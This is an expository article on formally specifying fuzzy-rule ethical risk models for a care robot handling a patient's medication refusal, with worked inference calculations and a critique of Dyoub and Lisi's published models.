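# Formal specification of ethical decision-making models based on ethical risk assessment

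## Ethical risk, formal specification and degrees of truth

An ethical decision-making model is a procedure by which a machine chooses an action when the choice could harm or wrong somebody. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that builds such procedures, have drawn on moral theories, lists of duties and collections of past cases. A newer approach starts from risk. Designers list the possible harms, give the machine rules for estimating how serious the danger is in a given situation, and add rules that match each level of danger to an action. If they write this in a notation with an exact meaning, others can check the rules for gaps and contradictions before the machine is used with patients. Abeer Dyoub and Francesca Lisi, computer scientists at the University of Bari, have developed this approach in a series of papers since 2024, using the same example in each.

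### A patient refuses her medicine

A care robot brings a patient her medicine on time, and she refuses it. The robot must decide whether to try to change her mind or accept her answer as final. She is a competent adult, which in medical ethics means she can make decisions about her own treatment. *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2024) presents the original version of this case, in which the patient has one chronic disease and no other health problem, and a daily dose controls the disease and lets her live normally. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) limits the robot to three options: accept the refusal, try again later, or try again now.

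The robot uses two ratings, each from 0 to 10. A doctor rates the severity of the patient's condition at a periodic check and enters the rating in the patient's medical record, where the robot can look it up. The robot itself rates the patient's mental condition, using a conversation with her and observations such as her movements and facial expression. A mental condition rating of 10 means that she is depressed.

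The case is a dilemma because three of the four standard principles of biomedical ethics apply to it and conflict. Respect for autonomy, the duty to let people run their own lives, favours accepting her answer. Beneficence, the duty to do good, and nonmaleficence, the duty not to do harm, favour trying again if the missed dose would hurt her. Her reason for refusing may also be cause for concern.

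Dyoub and Lisi adapted the case from MedEthEx, a medical ethics advisor that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented in 2005. MedEthEx is based on prima facie duties, which are binding unless a weightier duty overrides them. According to Dyoub and Lisi, the program assigns a weight to each duty, calculates how far each possible action satisfies each duty, and picks the action with the largest weighted sum. For example, if accepting the refusal scores +1 for autonomy and −1 for beneficence, and trying again scores the reverse, then with weights A and B for the two duties, accepting totals A − B and trying again totals B − A. The program therefore always picks the action that satisfies the heavier duty. Finer scores would give the facts of the case more influence, but the weights would still determine how much autonomy the program gives up for how much benefit. Dyoub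 and Lisi object that the basis for choosing the weights is unclear. This objection is fair, but it also applies to their own work once they have more than one kind of harm to compare.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The vocabulary of risk comes from safety engineering, and its best-known extension to ethics is a British standard for robots, BS 8611. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, quote the definitions from the 2016 edition. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", an ethical hazard is a potential source of ethical harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of ethical harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. BS 8611:2023 superseded the 2016 edition on 27 March 2023, according to the Standards.ie catalogue entry *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), and Standards New Zealand's *Robots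 and robotic devices* (2023) lists the new edition as current.

That definition of ethical harm omits bodily injury because older safety standards already deal with physical hazards. Dyoub and Lisi's examples of ethical risk include physical harm such as injury or death, mental harm such as anxiety or addiction, and violations of autonomy, privacy, trust and fairness. This wider sense suits the medication case better, since the first concern there is that the patient falls ill. Ethical harm, then, is damage to a person's body, mind, autonomy, privacy, trust or fair treatment, and ethical risk is how likely and how severe such damage is, given exposure to a hazard. The medication case contains at least two hazards. A missed dose could damage the patient's health, and a robot that keeps insisting could damage her autonomy and her trust in it. Reducing one of these risks tends to raise the other.

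Winfield and Winkle describe three usual stages of risk assessment: identifying the hazards, judging how acceptable and how serious the resulting risks are, and deciding what to do about them. Their example is an imaginary internet-connected teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a mode that lets parents watch and listen remotely. They rate the risk of parents coming to rely on the bear for childminding as high, and recommend removing the remote mode. They rate the risk of a child playing with the bear obsessively as medium, and suggest that the bear could announce that it needs to sleep. They warn that the process is subjective and that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust.

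People carry out that kind of assessment before the product exists and record the results in a table for others to read. In Dyoub and Lisi's approach, people still list the harms and write the rules in advance, but the robot estimates the current level of risk for a particular patient and chooses an action to match. The robot therefore needs a definition of "high" risk in advance, whereas a design team can discuss the term until it reaches some agreement.

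### From guideline to specification

Imagine a hospital guideline that reads "respect a refusal unless the patient's health is at serious risk". A nurse can work with it. Two programmers who try to turn it into code will probably disagree about what counts as serious, whether the patient's low mood matters, and what the robot should do when the risk is middling. A formal specification is a description in a language with exact syntax and exact meaning, so that a reader can derive properties of the system from the description alone. Two lines from the model that Dyoub and Lisi wrote for the medication case, leaving out the numbers attached to them, look like this:

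Severity(high) ∧ Mental(bad) → Risk(high)

Risk(high) → Action(tryAgainNow)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". A risk rule is a line that leads from facts about the patient to a level of risk, and a decision rule is a line that leads from a level of risk to an action. Together, these rules mean that a severely ill patient in a bad mental state immediately gets a second attempt. Anyone who objects to this result can see which line to dispute.

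We can also check directly that the model assigns exactly one risk level to every combination of severity and mental condition. It has three terms for severity (low, medium, high) and three for mental condition (good, average, bad), which makes nine combinations. Written out in full, the model has nine risk rules, one for each combination. We can't show this for the hospital's guideline, because it has no defined terms or rules to count.

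Dyoub and Lisi wanted a formal specification because, they write, most implementations of machine ethics come with no evaluation or only an informal one, often a handful of example scenarios, and very few come with a formal proof. They therefore define a model as a name plus sets of factors, risk levels, actions and rules, so that a program can convert the rules into a graph and search it for errors. What doctors or other experts expect can be written in the same form and compared with the model item by item.

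A precisely stated rule can still be cruel, and a precise statement is not always available. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade summary of the British standard, an ethical risk assessment requires a precise ethical specification for the robot, which may be difficult to obtain. The summary adds that a check of the robot's ethics could well give different results with different users. The standard consists of guidance and recommendations, and a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it.

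### Why begin with risk

Dyoub and Lisi argue against simply programming a robot with a moral theory because the main theories conflict. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, deontologists by the rules it keeps or breaks, and virtue ethicists by whether a person of good character would do it. In the case of the patient who refuses her medicine, a consequentialist might press her to take it if the dose would spare her enough suffering, while a deontologist might hold that her refusal must be respected. Dyoub and Lisi regard the theories as fundamentally incompatible and consider a blend of them a flawed basis for building ethical machines.

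Dyoub and Lisi add that a moral theory explains what is right or wrong and why, but does not supply a procedure for deciding. They recommend that developers ask more practical questions: what harm could this system do, how might people use it to cause harm, and which features should it have or lack as a result? In the 2025 paper, they suggest that the values of one domain, such as home care, are a more workable target than a universal moral theory.

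The point about procedures seems to me-independent of any quarrel between theories, and it is the stronger of the two.

Designers who agreed on a single theory would still have to work out what the robot should do at the bedside. The conflict between theories is a weaker argument, because people who disagree about theory often agree about a particular patient, and MedEthEx worked from a list of duties without settling which theory is true. The principles also reappear in the later models. In *fEDM+*, Dyoub and Lisi (2026) label every rule with the principles behind it: autonomy for accepting the refusal when risk is low, and beneficence and nonmaleficence for trying again now when risk is high.

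The European Union's AI Act adds a legal motive, since it sorts AI applications by their potential to cause harm and sets obligations accordingly. Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi (2025) point out in *ff4ERA* that it remains hard to get from such broad categories to the design of one system and the decisions it makes while running. A model that computes risk case by case could fill some of that gap. Its designers need not commit to one moral theory, since they can enter a breach of privacy or fairness as another harm, but someone must still make an ethical choice about which harms to include.

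### Degrees of truth

Words such as "severe" are hard to use in exact rules because they have no sharp boundary. If a designer counts a condition as severe from a rating of 7 upwards, the robot may treat a patient quite differently when her rating rises from 6.9 to 7.0, even though her condition has hardly changed. Fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh developed in the 1960s, avoids this jump by letting a thing belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1, whereas classical set theory allows only full membership or none. A membership function gives the degree for every possible value.

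The triangular function is among the simplest. It has three parameters, a, b and c. The degree is 0 up to a, rises in a straight line to 1 at b, and falls in a straight line back to 0 at c. On the rising side the formula is

μ(x) = (x − a) / (b − a)

where x is the measured value and μ(x) its membership degree. For "high" severity, on a scale from 1 to 10, Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi set a = 5 and b = c = 10, so the triangle has a rising side only. A patient with severity 8 therefore has a "high" severity to the degree (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6.

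A value can belong to neighbouring terms at once. "Medium" severity in the same model is a triangle from 3 to 7 with its peak at 5. A patient's severity of 6 is medium to degree 0.5 and high to degree 0.2, so rules about both terms partly apply. A severity of 8 lies outside the medium triangle, so its degree should be 0, but the paper's table lists 0.15. In the 2024 and 2025 models of the medication case, Dyoub and Lisi use a trapezoid instead of a triangle, which gives a range of values the full degree of 1.

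There is no longer a sharp cutoff, but the score still depends on the designer's judgement. The designer chose to make "high" begin at 5 and become complete only at 10. If it were complete at 8, the same patient would have scored 1 instead of 0.6.

### Fit, chance and confidence

The 0.6 expresses how well the word "high" fits a severity of 8, even if the 8 is known exactly. It is not a probability, which concerns something that may or may not happen. If 5 in every 100 patients like this one ended up in hospital after missing a dose, her probability of going to hospital would be 0.05, however well or badly "high" described her illness. Degrees of fit also need not add up to 1, unlike the probabilities of three categories that exclude each other and cover every case. The patient with severity 6 had degrees of 0.5 for medium, 0.2 for high and, since the "low" triangle ends at 5, 0 for low,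 which add up to 0.7.

Experts' confidence in a rule is different from the degree to which its conditions are true. Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi attach a certainty factor of 0.8 to the rule that high severity, high blood pressure or high temperature means a high risk of physical harm. This factor is the same for every patient. A patient with severity 10 fully meets the condition of "high" severity, but an expert may still doubt that this means a high risk of physical harm. Ordinary fuzzy inference does not account for how reliable a rule is, so the certainty factor has to be added separately.

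Even specialists can confuse these quantities. Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi also give each input a degree of belief, which is meant to reflect confidence in the evidence rather than how well the input fits a category. For high severity they use 0.62 and describe it as a value from the earlier fuzzification step, which should measure only fit. Their table for that step has 0.60, and the calculation does not explain the difference.

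The models' output can cause the same confusion because it is a percentage. In the *ff4ERA* example, the risk of physical harm is 78%. This figure is a position on a scale from 0 to 100, calculated from the membership functions and the rules, and does not mean that 78 out of 100 such patients would come to harm. No input in the example is a probability either, so anything the experts know about the likelihood of harm has to be built into the rules they wrote. BS 8611, by contrast, defines an ethical risk as a probability, so a regulator could not meaningfully compare a risk figure based on that definition with the models' output.

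The distinction also limits one of the arguments for using fuzzy logic. Dyoub and Lisi apply the word "fuzziness" to imprecision, vagueness and incomplete knowledge alike, and call morality fuzzy partly because it varies with culture and personal perspective. Membership degrees handle vagueness well, but they do little for a robot that does not know whether the patient has already taken a dose. That robot needs probabilities or better information. And if one doctor would accept the refusal while another would insist, the two disagree, and there may be no intermediate answer that either would endorse.

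### The papers in order

The November 2024 workshop paper computes a risk level and leaves the choice of action to a larger, future system. It uses five terms for each quantity, such as very low to very high for risk. In July 2025 Dyoub and Lisi published that larger system, the fuzzy ethical decision-making model (fEDM). They cut the terms to three, added decision rules, and showed how to check the rules for errors and compare them with one written model of expert expectations. Only the risk module had been implemented by then.

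*ff4ERA* followed in August 2025, with Letteri as a third author. It returns to risk assessment and considers three harms in the medication case: physical harm, violation of autonomy and loss of trust. It gives each harm a score that combines its risk level, the certainty of the inference and the importance experts give to the harm. By January 2026, Dyoub and Lisi had also written a paper with Baldi and D'Asaro on a different technique, weighted argumentation about ethical principles and actions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) cites that paper.

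Dyoub and Lisi's extended model, fEDM+, dates from 25 February 2026. It labels rules with principles and replaces the single model of expert expectations with several, one for each group of stakeholders. By then they had implemented the whole medication model in Python, but they left automating the checks to future work. The fEDM+ paper lists another of their papers, *A Fuzzy Approach to Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making in Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, as accepted for the IEEE Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Granada on 8–10 May 2026. They use "symbiotic" for AI systems that work closely with people and adapt to them, as the care robot does.

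## How harms, factors, actions and rules are written down

Before a hospital can give a robot rules about risk, someone has to decide which harms the rules should cover. Winfield and Winkle's study of RoboTed, their imaginary teddy bear, shows in some detail how people can list those harms.

### From a product description to a list of hazards

Winfield and Winkle first list the bear's functions. It has a child-minding mode for parents, recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs and tickles, tells stories that the child can interrupt, and sings songs. They then list its technology, which includes speech recognition and a chatbot that run in the cloud, and motorised limbs for shuffling and crawling. Many of the hazards come from these two lists. Somebody could trip over the bear while it crawls, so it should make a crawling sound. The chatbot could lead a child to believe that the bear has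 feelings for her, so its designers should rule out phrases such as "I like you". Hackers could access a connected bear's sensors and controls, so it needs strong encryption and good password protection.

The finished list has thirteen hazards: two physical, five psychological, three to do with privacy and security, and three environmental. Winfield and Winkle rate four of them high, eight medium and one low. The low one is the "uncanny valley", the fear people can feel towards a robot that looks almost alive, which they think is unlikely with a teddy bear. They introduce the ratings as judgements of likelihood alone, but they cite the consequences as well as the risk when they recommend dropping the child-minding function. Human readers can cope with severity being considered informally like this, but a robot takes it into account only if someone has written it into a rule.

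Some of the hazards affect each other. A child may not know whether the bear is talking on its own or her parents are listening through it. She may tell it a secret that they overhear, or confide something she wants them to know when nobody is listening. Winfield and Winkle suggest that the bear use the parents' voice in child-minding mode, though dropping that mode would remove the confusion. The data log is a harder problem because investigators could hardly find out what had happened in an accident without one, but a log of a child's play threatens her privacy. Winfield and Winkle would keep only the last few hours of data and store them inside the bear.

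Winfield and Winkle started from the British standard BS 8611, which lists twenty ethical hazards and risks in four categories: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. They also found several hazards that the standard lacked, including weak security, the absence of a data log, and the fact that the toy bear could not be repaired or recycled. They warn that no assessment is certain to find every risk, and advise design teams to consult psychologists and a varied group of potential users, and to repeat the assessment over the product's life.

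### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A designer needs to know how much risk a hazard poses and what would reduce it, which a list of hazards does not show. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, find this too coarse for deciding what to do. They borrow from research on natural disasters a division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, all of which must be present for there to be any risk. The hazard is the source of the potential harm, such as a volcanic eruption. Exposure is who or what the hazard could affect, such as the people and buildings near the volcano. Vulnerability is how badly those people or buildings would suffer, which depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans.

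Each component can be reduced in a different way. Several countries removed a hazard when they banned asbestos. An authority that closes a cracked bridge reduces exposure, and a spam filter makes email users less vulnerable. The main concern also differs between systems. With a program that detects skin cancer, it is the hazard, because a wrong diagnosis can kill. With a system that recommends videos, it is exposure, because the system does little damage to any one person but reaches an enormous number of people. Zanotti and colleagues think it is vulnerability with social robots in the care of older adults. Few people meet any one robot, and its errors are mostly social, such as misreading an emotion.

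Dyoub and Lisi cite this division in their 2024 paper. In their own example, the hazard is a missed dose and the person exposed is the patient. The model's two factors, the severity of her illness and her mental condition, mainly concern her vulnerability. The model has no factor for the hazard itself, such as which medicine she has refused or how many doses she has missed. A doctor updates the severity rating only at periodic checks, so a patient who refuses her medicine five days running could have the same rating on the fifth day as on the first.

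### Harms, wrongs and the people in the room

A list of harms can also leave out wrongs that hurt nobody. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) criticise the BS 8611 definition of ethical risk for concentrating on harms. Many moral views, they argue, also recognise wrongs, which fail to respect a person or her rights whether or not she suffers. Their example is someone who drives recklessly and hits nobody. Likewise, a robot that asks a competent patient the same question five times may wrong her even if she doesn't mind much.

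One reply is to count a violated right as a harm, as Dyoub and Lisi do when they include autonomy and privacy among their kinds of ethical risk. Douglas and colleagues find this unsatisfactory, partly because it hides cases where someone is harmed but not wronged, or wronged but not harmed. Instead, they define an ethical risk as the possibility that a stakeholder in an AI system fails in a responsibility towards another stakeholder. Stakeholders are the people and groups who affect the system or are affected by it. In a case study they draw on, an AI program that designs attachments for surgical robots had eight kinds of stakeholder, including patients, surgeons, the radiologists who supply the scans and the people who print the tools.

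For every risk, Douglas and colleagues ask who decides about it, who benefits and who is exposed, so an assessor needs a list of people as well as a list of harms. In the medication case, the patient is exposed to the risk and stands to benefit from the robot's care. She decides whether to swallow the tablet, but the experts who write the rules decide how often the robot will ask. Douglas and colleagues would say that her dependence on the experts' decisions puts her at ethical risk. They assume that only humans have moral responsibility, so if the robot pesters her, the people behind it are responsible.

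A group of Norwegian researchers has tried to build such questions into methods that organisations already use. In *Ethical Risk Assessment of AI in Practice Methodology*, Murashova, Lindblom and colleagues (2025) worked with public and private organisations to combine CORAS, a diagram-based method of security risk analysis, with the Story Dialog Method, in which participants discuss stories from their own experience. They concluded that ethical risk assessment of AI is feasible in practice, but they had to deal with differences between sectors and unequal power among participants. *Ethical risk assessment of AI in practice* (Murashova, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting method, ENACT, as a qualitative method with three steps.

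Slides from the University of Oslo (2020) on security risk assessment outline how a workshop with threat diagrams runs. People from different backgrounds first identify the assets they want to protect, then brainstorm about threats, vulnerabilities and unwanted incidents. In the medication case, a team might list the patient's health, her right to refuse and her trust in the robot before writing any rules. Starting with assets seems a good habit because the notation that Dyoub and Lisi use for the next stage has no separate place for assets or stakeholders.

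### The parts of a model and of a rule

In their 2025 paper, Dyoub and Lisi define a fuzzy ethical decision-making model as a list of five parts:

fEDM = (name, ERFs, ERLs, As/Ds, FERs)

The ethically relevant factors (ERFs) are the facts about the case that the robot takes as input. Dyoub and Lisi call the possible ethical risk levels (ERLs) internal states, because the robot calculates them from the facts before reaching a decision. The As/Ds are the actions or decisions open to the robot. The fuzzy ethical rules (FERs) include both risk rules and decision rules. A central program, the decision engine, passes the factors to a risk-assessment module, receives a risk level and applies the decision rules to find an action. Dyoub and Lisi allow for an engine that learns decision rules from data, but in their implementation human experts write the rules by hand.

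A rule has four parts:

R = (name, AntS, ConS, CF)

AntS is the set of antecedents, the conditions after "if". It consists of one or more groups of conditions, with "and" between conditions in a group and "or" between groups. Each condition pairs a factor or a risk level with a fuzzy set, as in Severity(high). ConS is the set of consequents, the conclusions after "then". Each consequent pairs a risk level or an action with a value. CF is the certainty factor, the experts' confidence in the rule.

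Dyoub and Lisi distinguish three types of rule by what they connect:

- from factors to risk levels (ERFs → RLs)
- from risk levels to actions (RLs → As/Ds)
- from factors directly to actions (ERFs → As/Ds)

The definition of a rule also allows a kind not in this list, which combines a risk level with another factor, such as "if the risk is low and the long-term consequences are minor, accept". Dyoub and Lisi later use a rule of this kind.

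### The medication case in six rules

The model for the medication case is called PatientEDMm. Its two factors, Severity and Mental, have three values each, and it has three risk levels (low, medium and high) and three actions (accept, tryAgainLater and tryAgainNow). The symbol ∨ means "or", and the number at the end of each rule is its certainty factor. R1 joins four pairs of ratings with "or" and R3 joins three, so the list puts the conditions of these two rules in words:

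- **R1:** medium severity with a good mental condition, or low severity with a good, an average or a bad one → Risk(low), 0.80
- **R2:** (Severity(high) ∧ Mental(good)) ∨ (Severity(medium) ∧ Mental(average)) → Risk(medium), 0.70
- **R3:** medium severity with a bad mental condition, or high severity with an average or a bad one → Risk(high), 0.90
- **R4:** Risk(low) → Action(accept), 0.80
- **R5:** Risk(high) → Action(tryAgainNow), 0.90
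- **R6:** Risk(medium) → Action(tryAgainLater), 0.70

Under R1, the robot treats a refusal as low risk if the patient is only mildly ill, even if she is depressed, or if she is moderately ill but in good mental condition. Under R2, the risk is medium if she is severely ill but mentally well, or if both ratings are in the middle. Under R3, the risk is high for all remaining combinations, in which she is at least moderately ill and her mental condition adds to the risk.

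The other three rules determine what the robot does at each risk level. R4 makes the robot accept the patient's answer as final. It doesn't tell the robot to record the refusal or monitor her, whereas the University of Oslo slides require even low risks to be monitored. R6 makes the robot leave and return later, but doesn't specify when. R5 makes it ask again immediately.

Together, the two steps determine the robot's response to each kind of patient. In the table, each rating fits one term completely. The next section explains the calculation for ratings that fall between terms.

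| | Mental condition good | Mental condition average | Mental condition bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity low** | Low risk: accept | Low risk: accept | Low risk: accept |
| **Severity medium** | Low risk: accept | Medium risk: try later | High risk: try now |
| **Severity high** | Medium risk: try later | High risk: try now | High risk: try now |

The bottom row is the most contentious. No entry in it lets the robot accept a severely ill patient's refusal. The robot will come back even if she is a competent adult, in good mental condition and clear about what she wants.

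The robot may also come back indefinitely. Neither factor records how often it has asked, so if the two ratings stay the same, the rules prescribe the same action after the tenth refusal as after the first. The robot judges the patient's mental condition partly from her conversation and facial expression, and a moderately ill patient may well seem worse after several unwanted visits. If her rating then slips from average to bad, the rules replace "try later" with "try now". A limit on attempts or an option to fetch a human would prevent this. In their 2024 paper, Dyoub and Lisi mention that the robot might consult the doctor, but this is not among the three actions of the 2025 model.

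A different problem is that the certainty factors record moral judgements in the same way as medical ones. The factor of 0.90 on R3 fairly naturally means that the experts are very confident that patients like this face a high risk. R5 also has a factor of 0.90, but its conclusion is an action, which can't be true or false. Its factor presumably means that the experts are confident that asking again is the right response to high risk, which is a moral judgement.

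### Splitting the rules

R1, R2 and R3 each pack several situations into one line. Before a program can check the model, Dyoub and Lisi rewrite it so that no rule contains "or", a step they call normalisation. It rests on an equivalence in ordinary logic. "If A or B, then C" makes the same claim as "if A then C" and "if B then C" together. The proof takes a few lines, using the fact that "if A then C" is equivalent to "not A, or C" (¬ means "not"):

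(A ∨ B) → C

= ¬(A ∨ B) ∨ C

= (¬A ∧ ¬B) ∨ C

= (¬A ∨ C) ∧ (¬B ∨ C)

= (A → C) ∧ (B → C)

R1 has four groups of conditions, so it becomes four rules. Each rule has one pair of ratings as its condition and low risk as its conclusion. The last is Severity(low) ∧ Mental(bad) → Risk(low).

R2 yields two rules and R3 yields three. R4, R5 and R6 contain no "or", so they stay as they are, and the total is 4 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12. The nine risk rules correspond to the nine cells of the table above. A rule with several conclusions can be split similarly, since "if A, then B and C" means "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". The medication case has no such rules.

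Splitting the rule also works for degrees of truth, because Dyoub and Lisi evaluate "or" by taking the highest degree among the alternatives, which they then multiply by the certainty factor. Suppose the three groups of conditions in R3 are true to degrees 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The original rule gives 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The split rules give 0.45, 0.18 and 0, so a program that keeps the highest result also gets 0.45.

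This holds only if every new rule keeps the certainty factor of the old one. Dyoub and Lisi print the twelve rules without certainty factors, so readers have to assume that the old ones carry over. The longer version would also let experts give each combination its own certainty factor, since each has its own rule. R3 gives the same 0.90 to a moderately ill patient in a bad mental state as to a severely ill one, though a doctor might be surer about the second.

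### What the notation shows and what it hides

Writing a model out like this exposes mistakes that would be hard to see in a paragraph of prose. The 2024 version of the medication case uses five terms for each quantity, which gives 25 combinations of severity and mental condition, and its rules cover all of them. But when severity is high, Dyoub and Lisi rate the patient's risk as very high if her mental condition is average, only high if it is bad, and very high again if it is very bad. They give no reason for the drop, and it looks like a slip. A check for missing combinations would not have found it, but anyone who reads down the column can see it. In the three-term version of 2025, shown in the table above, risk never falls as either rating worsens.

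The notation is less clear about what its terms mean. The 2025 listing names the values low, medium and high but doesn't give the membership functions behind them, so two hospitals could adopt the same six rules and define "high" differently, and their robots could then treat the same patient differently. The listing also doesn't explain why a bad mental condition raises the risk. Perhaps a depressed patient is physically more fragile, or perhaps her refusal is less likely to reflect what she really wants. The second reason concerns her competence, but the model has no factor for that. It assumes she is a competent adult, and the same rules would apply if she were not.

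A larger omission is the harm that the robot might do to the patient's autonomy or trust by insisting. It is easy to miss because the listing just says "Risk", though Dyoub and Lisi explain in their text that the model assesses only the risk of physical harm to her. Trying again therefore never counts as a harm in the model, however often the robot does it. R4 is the only rule that respects her refusal, and it applies only when the risk to her health is low.

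Dyoub and Lisi would answer, correctly, that the example is deliberately simple and that the general definition can accommodate other risks, including violations of privacy and fairness. Their later work scores several kinds of harm separately and attaches moral principles to individual rules. A designer could also use the third type of rule to go directly from a patient's clear and settled wish to acceptance, whatever the risk level. The designer would then have to state which rule takes precedence when a severely ill patient has such a wish, which would make the disagreement explicit.

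But somebody has to think of the missing harm first, and the later stages of the method help little with that. The risk calculation uses only the factors in the model. The check for structural errors covers only the rules that exist, so a model that ignores autonomy altogether can pass it. Comparing the model with a referent, a written account of what experts expect, can reveal an omission if the experts thought of something the designers missed. In the 2025 paper, this comparison shows that the model lacks a third factor, the long-term consequences of going without the medicine. The referent doesn't mention the effects of repeated insistence, however, so the comparison can't reveal that gap.

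Lists compiled by outsiders provide some protection. CEN's *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017), a workshop agreement of the European Committee for Standardization rather than an official standard, defines ethical impact broadly enough to include rights, dignity, fairness and well-being as well as harm. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a more recent guide to assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, lists areas of potential concern and sectors where problems may arise. A team that compared the medication model with either document would have good reason to ask why the patient's dignity or rights were missing.

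Such lists also have gaps, as Winfield and Winkle found with BS 8611. Adding "loss of trust" to a list of harms does not change the robot's behaviour until someone chooses a factor the robot can measure and writes a rule that uses it. In the medication case, that factor could be the number of times the robot has already asked that day.

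## How fuzzy rules turn a situation into a risk level

The risk rules in the medication case use words such as "high" and "bad", while the robot has ratings such as 8 and 6. Dyoub and Lisi use Mamdani inference to turn these ratings into a risk level. Ebrahim Mamdani developed the method in the 1970s to control industrial processes using human operators' rules of thumb. *Mamdani Fuzzy Systems for Modelling and Simulation* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2018) divides it into four steps. The program calculates how well the ratings fit each rule's conditions, caps the fuzzy set in the rule's conclusion at that degree, combines the capped sets into one shape, and reduces that shape to a single number, the risk level. Dyoub and Lisi write that their 2026 extension, fEDM+, leaves this core mechanism unchanged.

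The most complete published example is the physical-harm calculation in *ff4ERA*. In their 2024 paper, Dyoub and Lisi asked what would happen if the patient's blood pressure or temperature were far out of range, and *ff4ERA* later added both as factors. The patient in the example scores 8 for severity, 6 for mental state, 7 for blood pressure and 9 for temperature, all on a scale from 1 to 10.

### From ratings to degrees

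The first step, fuzzification, converts each rating into membership degrees. For severity and mental state, the degree of "high" rises from 0 at a rating of 5 to 1 at a rating of 10. For blood pressure and temperature, it starts rising at 6, so a temperature rating of 9 is high to degree (9 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.75. The table gives the degrees recomputed from the published triangles and adds the *ff4ERA* value in brackets where it differs.

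| Rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity 8** | 0 | 0 (0.15) | 0.60 |
| **Mental state 6** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 (0.05) |
| **Blood pressure 7** | 0 | 0 (1.00) | 0.25 |
| **Temperature 9** | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The largest discrepancy is in blood pressure. The "medium" triangle ends at exactly 7, so a reading of 7 should have a degree of 0, but the published table has 1.00. This error doesn't affect the result because no physical-harm rule uses medium blood pressure, but the 0.15 for severity does affect it.

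There is also a small flaw in the formula itself. Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi give a one-line version of the triangular function, which they present as equivalent to the usual one:

μ(x) = max(0, min((x − a) / (b − a), (c − x) / (c − b)))

For every "high" term, b and c are both 10, so the second fraction divides by zero. The "low" terms have the same problem in the first fraction, because a and b are both 1. A formal specification should not require guesswork, even though any programmer would see what the formula is meant to do.

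### From degrees to a shape

The model has three rules for physical harm (PH):

- **PH-1:** Severity(high) ∨ BloodPressure(high) ∨ Temperature(high) → PH(high)
- **PH-2:** Severity(medium) ∧ Mental(medium) → PH(medium)
- **PH-3:** Severity(low) ∧ Mental(high) → PH(low)

PH-3 makes the most sense if a high rating means a good mental state. That would reverse the 2024 scale, on which 10 meant the patient was depressed.

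Mamdani inference takes the minimum for "and", so a combined condition is only as true as its weakest part. For "or" it takes the maximum. The three rules therefore apply to these degrees:

PH-1: max(0.60, 0.25, 0.75) = 0.75

PH-2: min(0, 0.50) = 0

PH-3: min(0, 0.20) = 0

Only PH-1 applies, or "fires", and the patient's temperature alone sets its strength. Her severity could drop from 8 to 7 without changing the result.

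The conclusion of PH-1 is high physical harm, which is a fuzzy set on the scale from 0 to 100. Its triangle begins at 50 and reaches a degree of 1 at 100. Since the rule fires at 0.75, the program cuts off everything above that height. The remaining shape rises from 50 to 87.5 and stays flat to 100. If other rules fired, the program would lay their cut-off sets over this one and keep the highest value at each point, a step called aggregation.

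### From the shape to a number

The last step, defuzzification, replaces the shape with one number. *ff4ERA* uses the centroid, the point on the scale at which the shape would balance if someone cut it out of card:

y* = ∫ y μ(y) dy / ∫ μ(y) dy

Here y is a position on the risk scale and μ(y) is the height of the shape there. The calculation is easy by hand, because the shape consists of a triangle and a rectangle. The triangle runs from 50 to 87.5, has an area of 14.0625 and balances at 75. The rectangle runs from 87.5 to 100, has an area of 9.375 and balances at 93.75. Together they give

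(14.0625 × 75 + 9.375 × 93.75) / (14.0625 + 9.375) = 82.5

The risk of physical harm is 82.5% when recomputed from the published functions and rules, whereas Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi report 78%. Part of the difference comes from the degree of 0.15 for medium severity. With that value, rule PH-2 also fires, at min(0.15, 0.50) = 0.15, and adds a low strip in the middle of the scale that moves the balance point to the left.

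This doesn't fully explain the 78%, because the centroid of the combined shape is 76.3%. A weighted average comes closer. *Radial Fuzzy Systems* (2015) describes it as a simplified version of the centroid method, in which each rule contributes the centre of its full output set, weighted by how strongly the rule fires. The centres of the medium and high triangles are 50 and 83.3, so the result is (0.15 × 50 + 0.75 × 83.3) / (0.15 + 0.75) = 77.8, which rounds to 78. The published figure may have been calculated this way, although the paper it comes from states the full centroid formula.

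A difference of four or five percentage points may not matter much to the patient, but the choice of method can make a larger difference. Izquierdo and Izquierdo discuss one method that takes the smallest value at which the shape reaches its maximum height, and another that takes the largest. For this patient, the first gives 87.5% and the second gives 100%. The rules and ratings are the same in both cases, so a risk level means little unless the specification also fixes the method.

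### The usable part of the scale

The centroid also limits which levels the model can produce. Even if PH-1 fires completely and no other rule fires, the result is the balance point of the full "high" triangle, which is 83.3%. The "low" triangle balances at 16.7%. Every level the model computes lies between those two figures, although the scale nominally runs from 0% to 100%. A level of 78% is therefore close to the highest the model can give, though a reader may take it to mean that the patient is some way short of the worst case.

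The centroid depends much more on where a shape lies than on how tall it is. If only PH-1 fires, and only to degree 0.01, the shape is a very thin strip over the upper half of the scale, but its centroid is still at about 75%. A temperature that barely counts as high can therefore produce almost the same risk level as one that fully counts as high.

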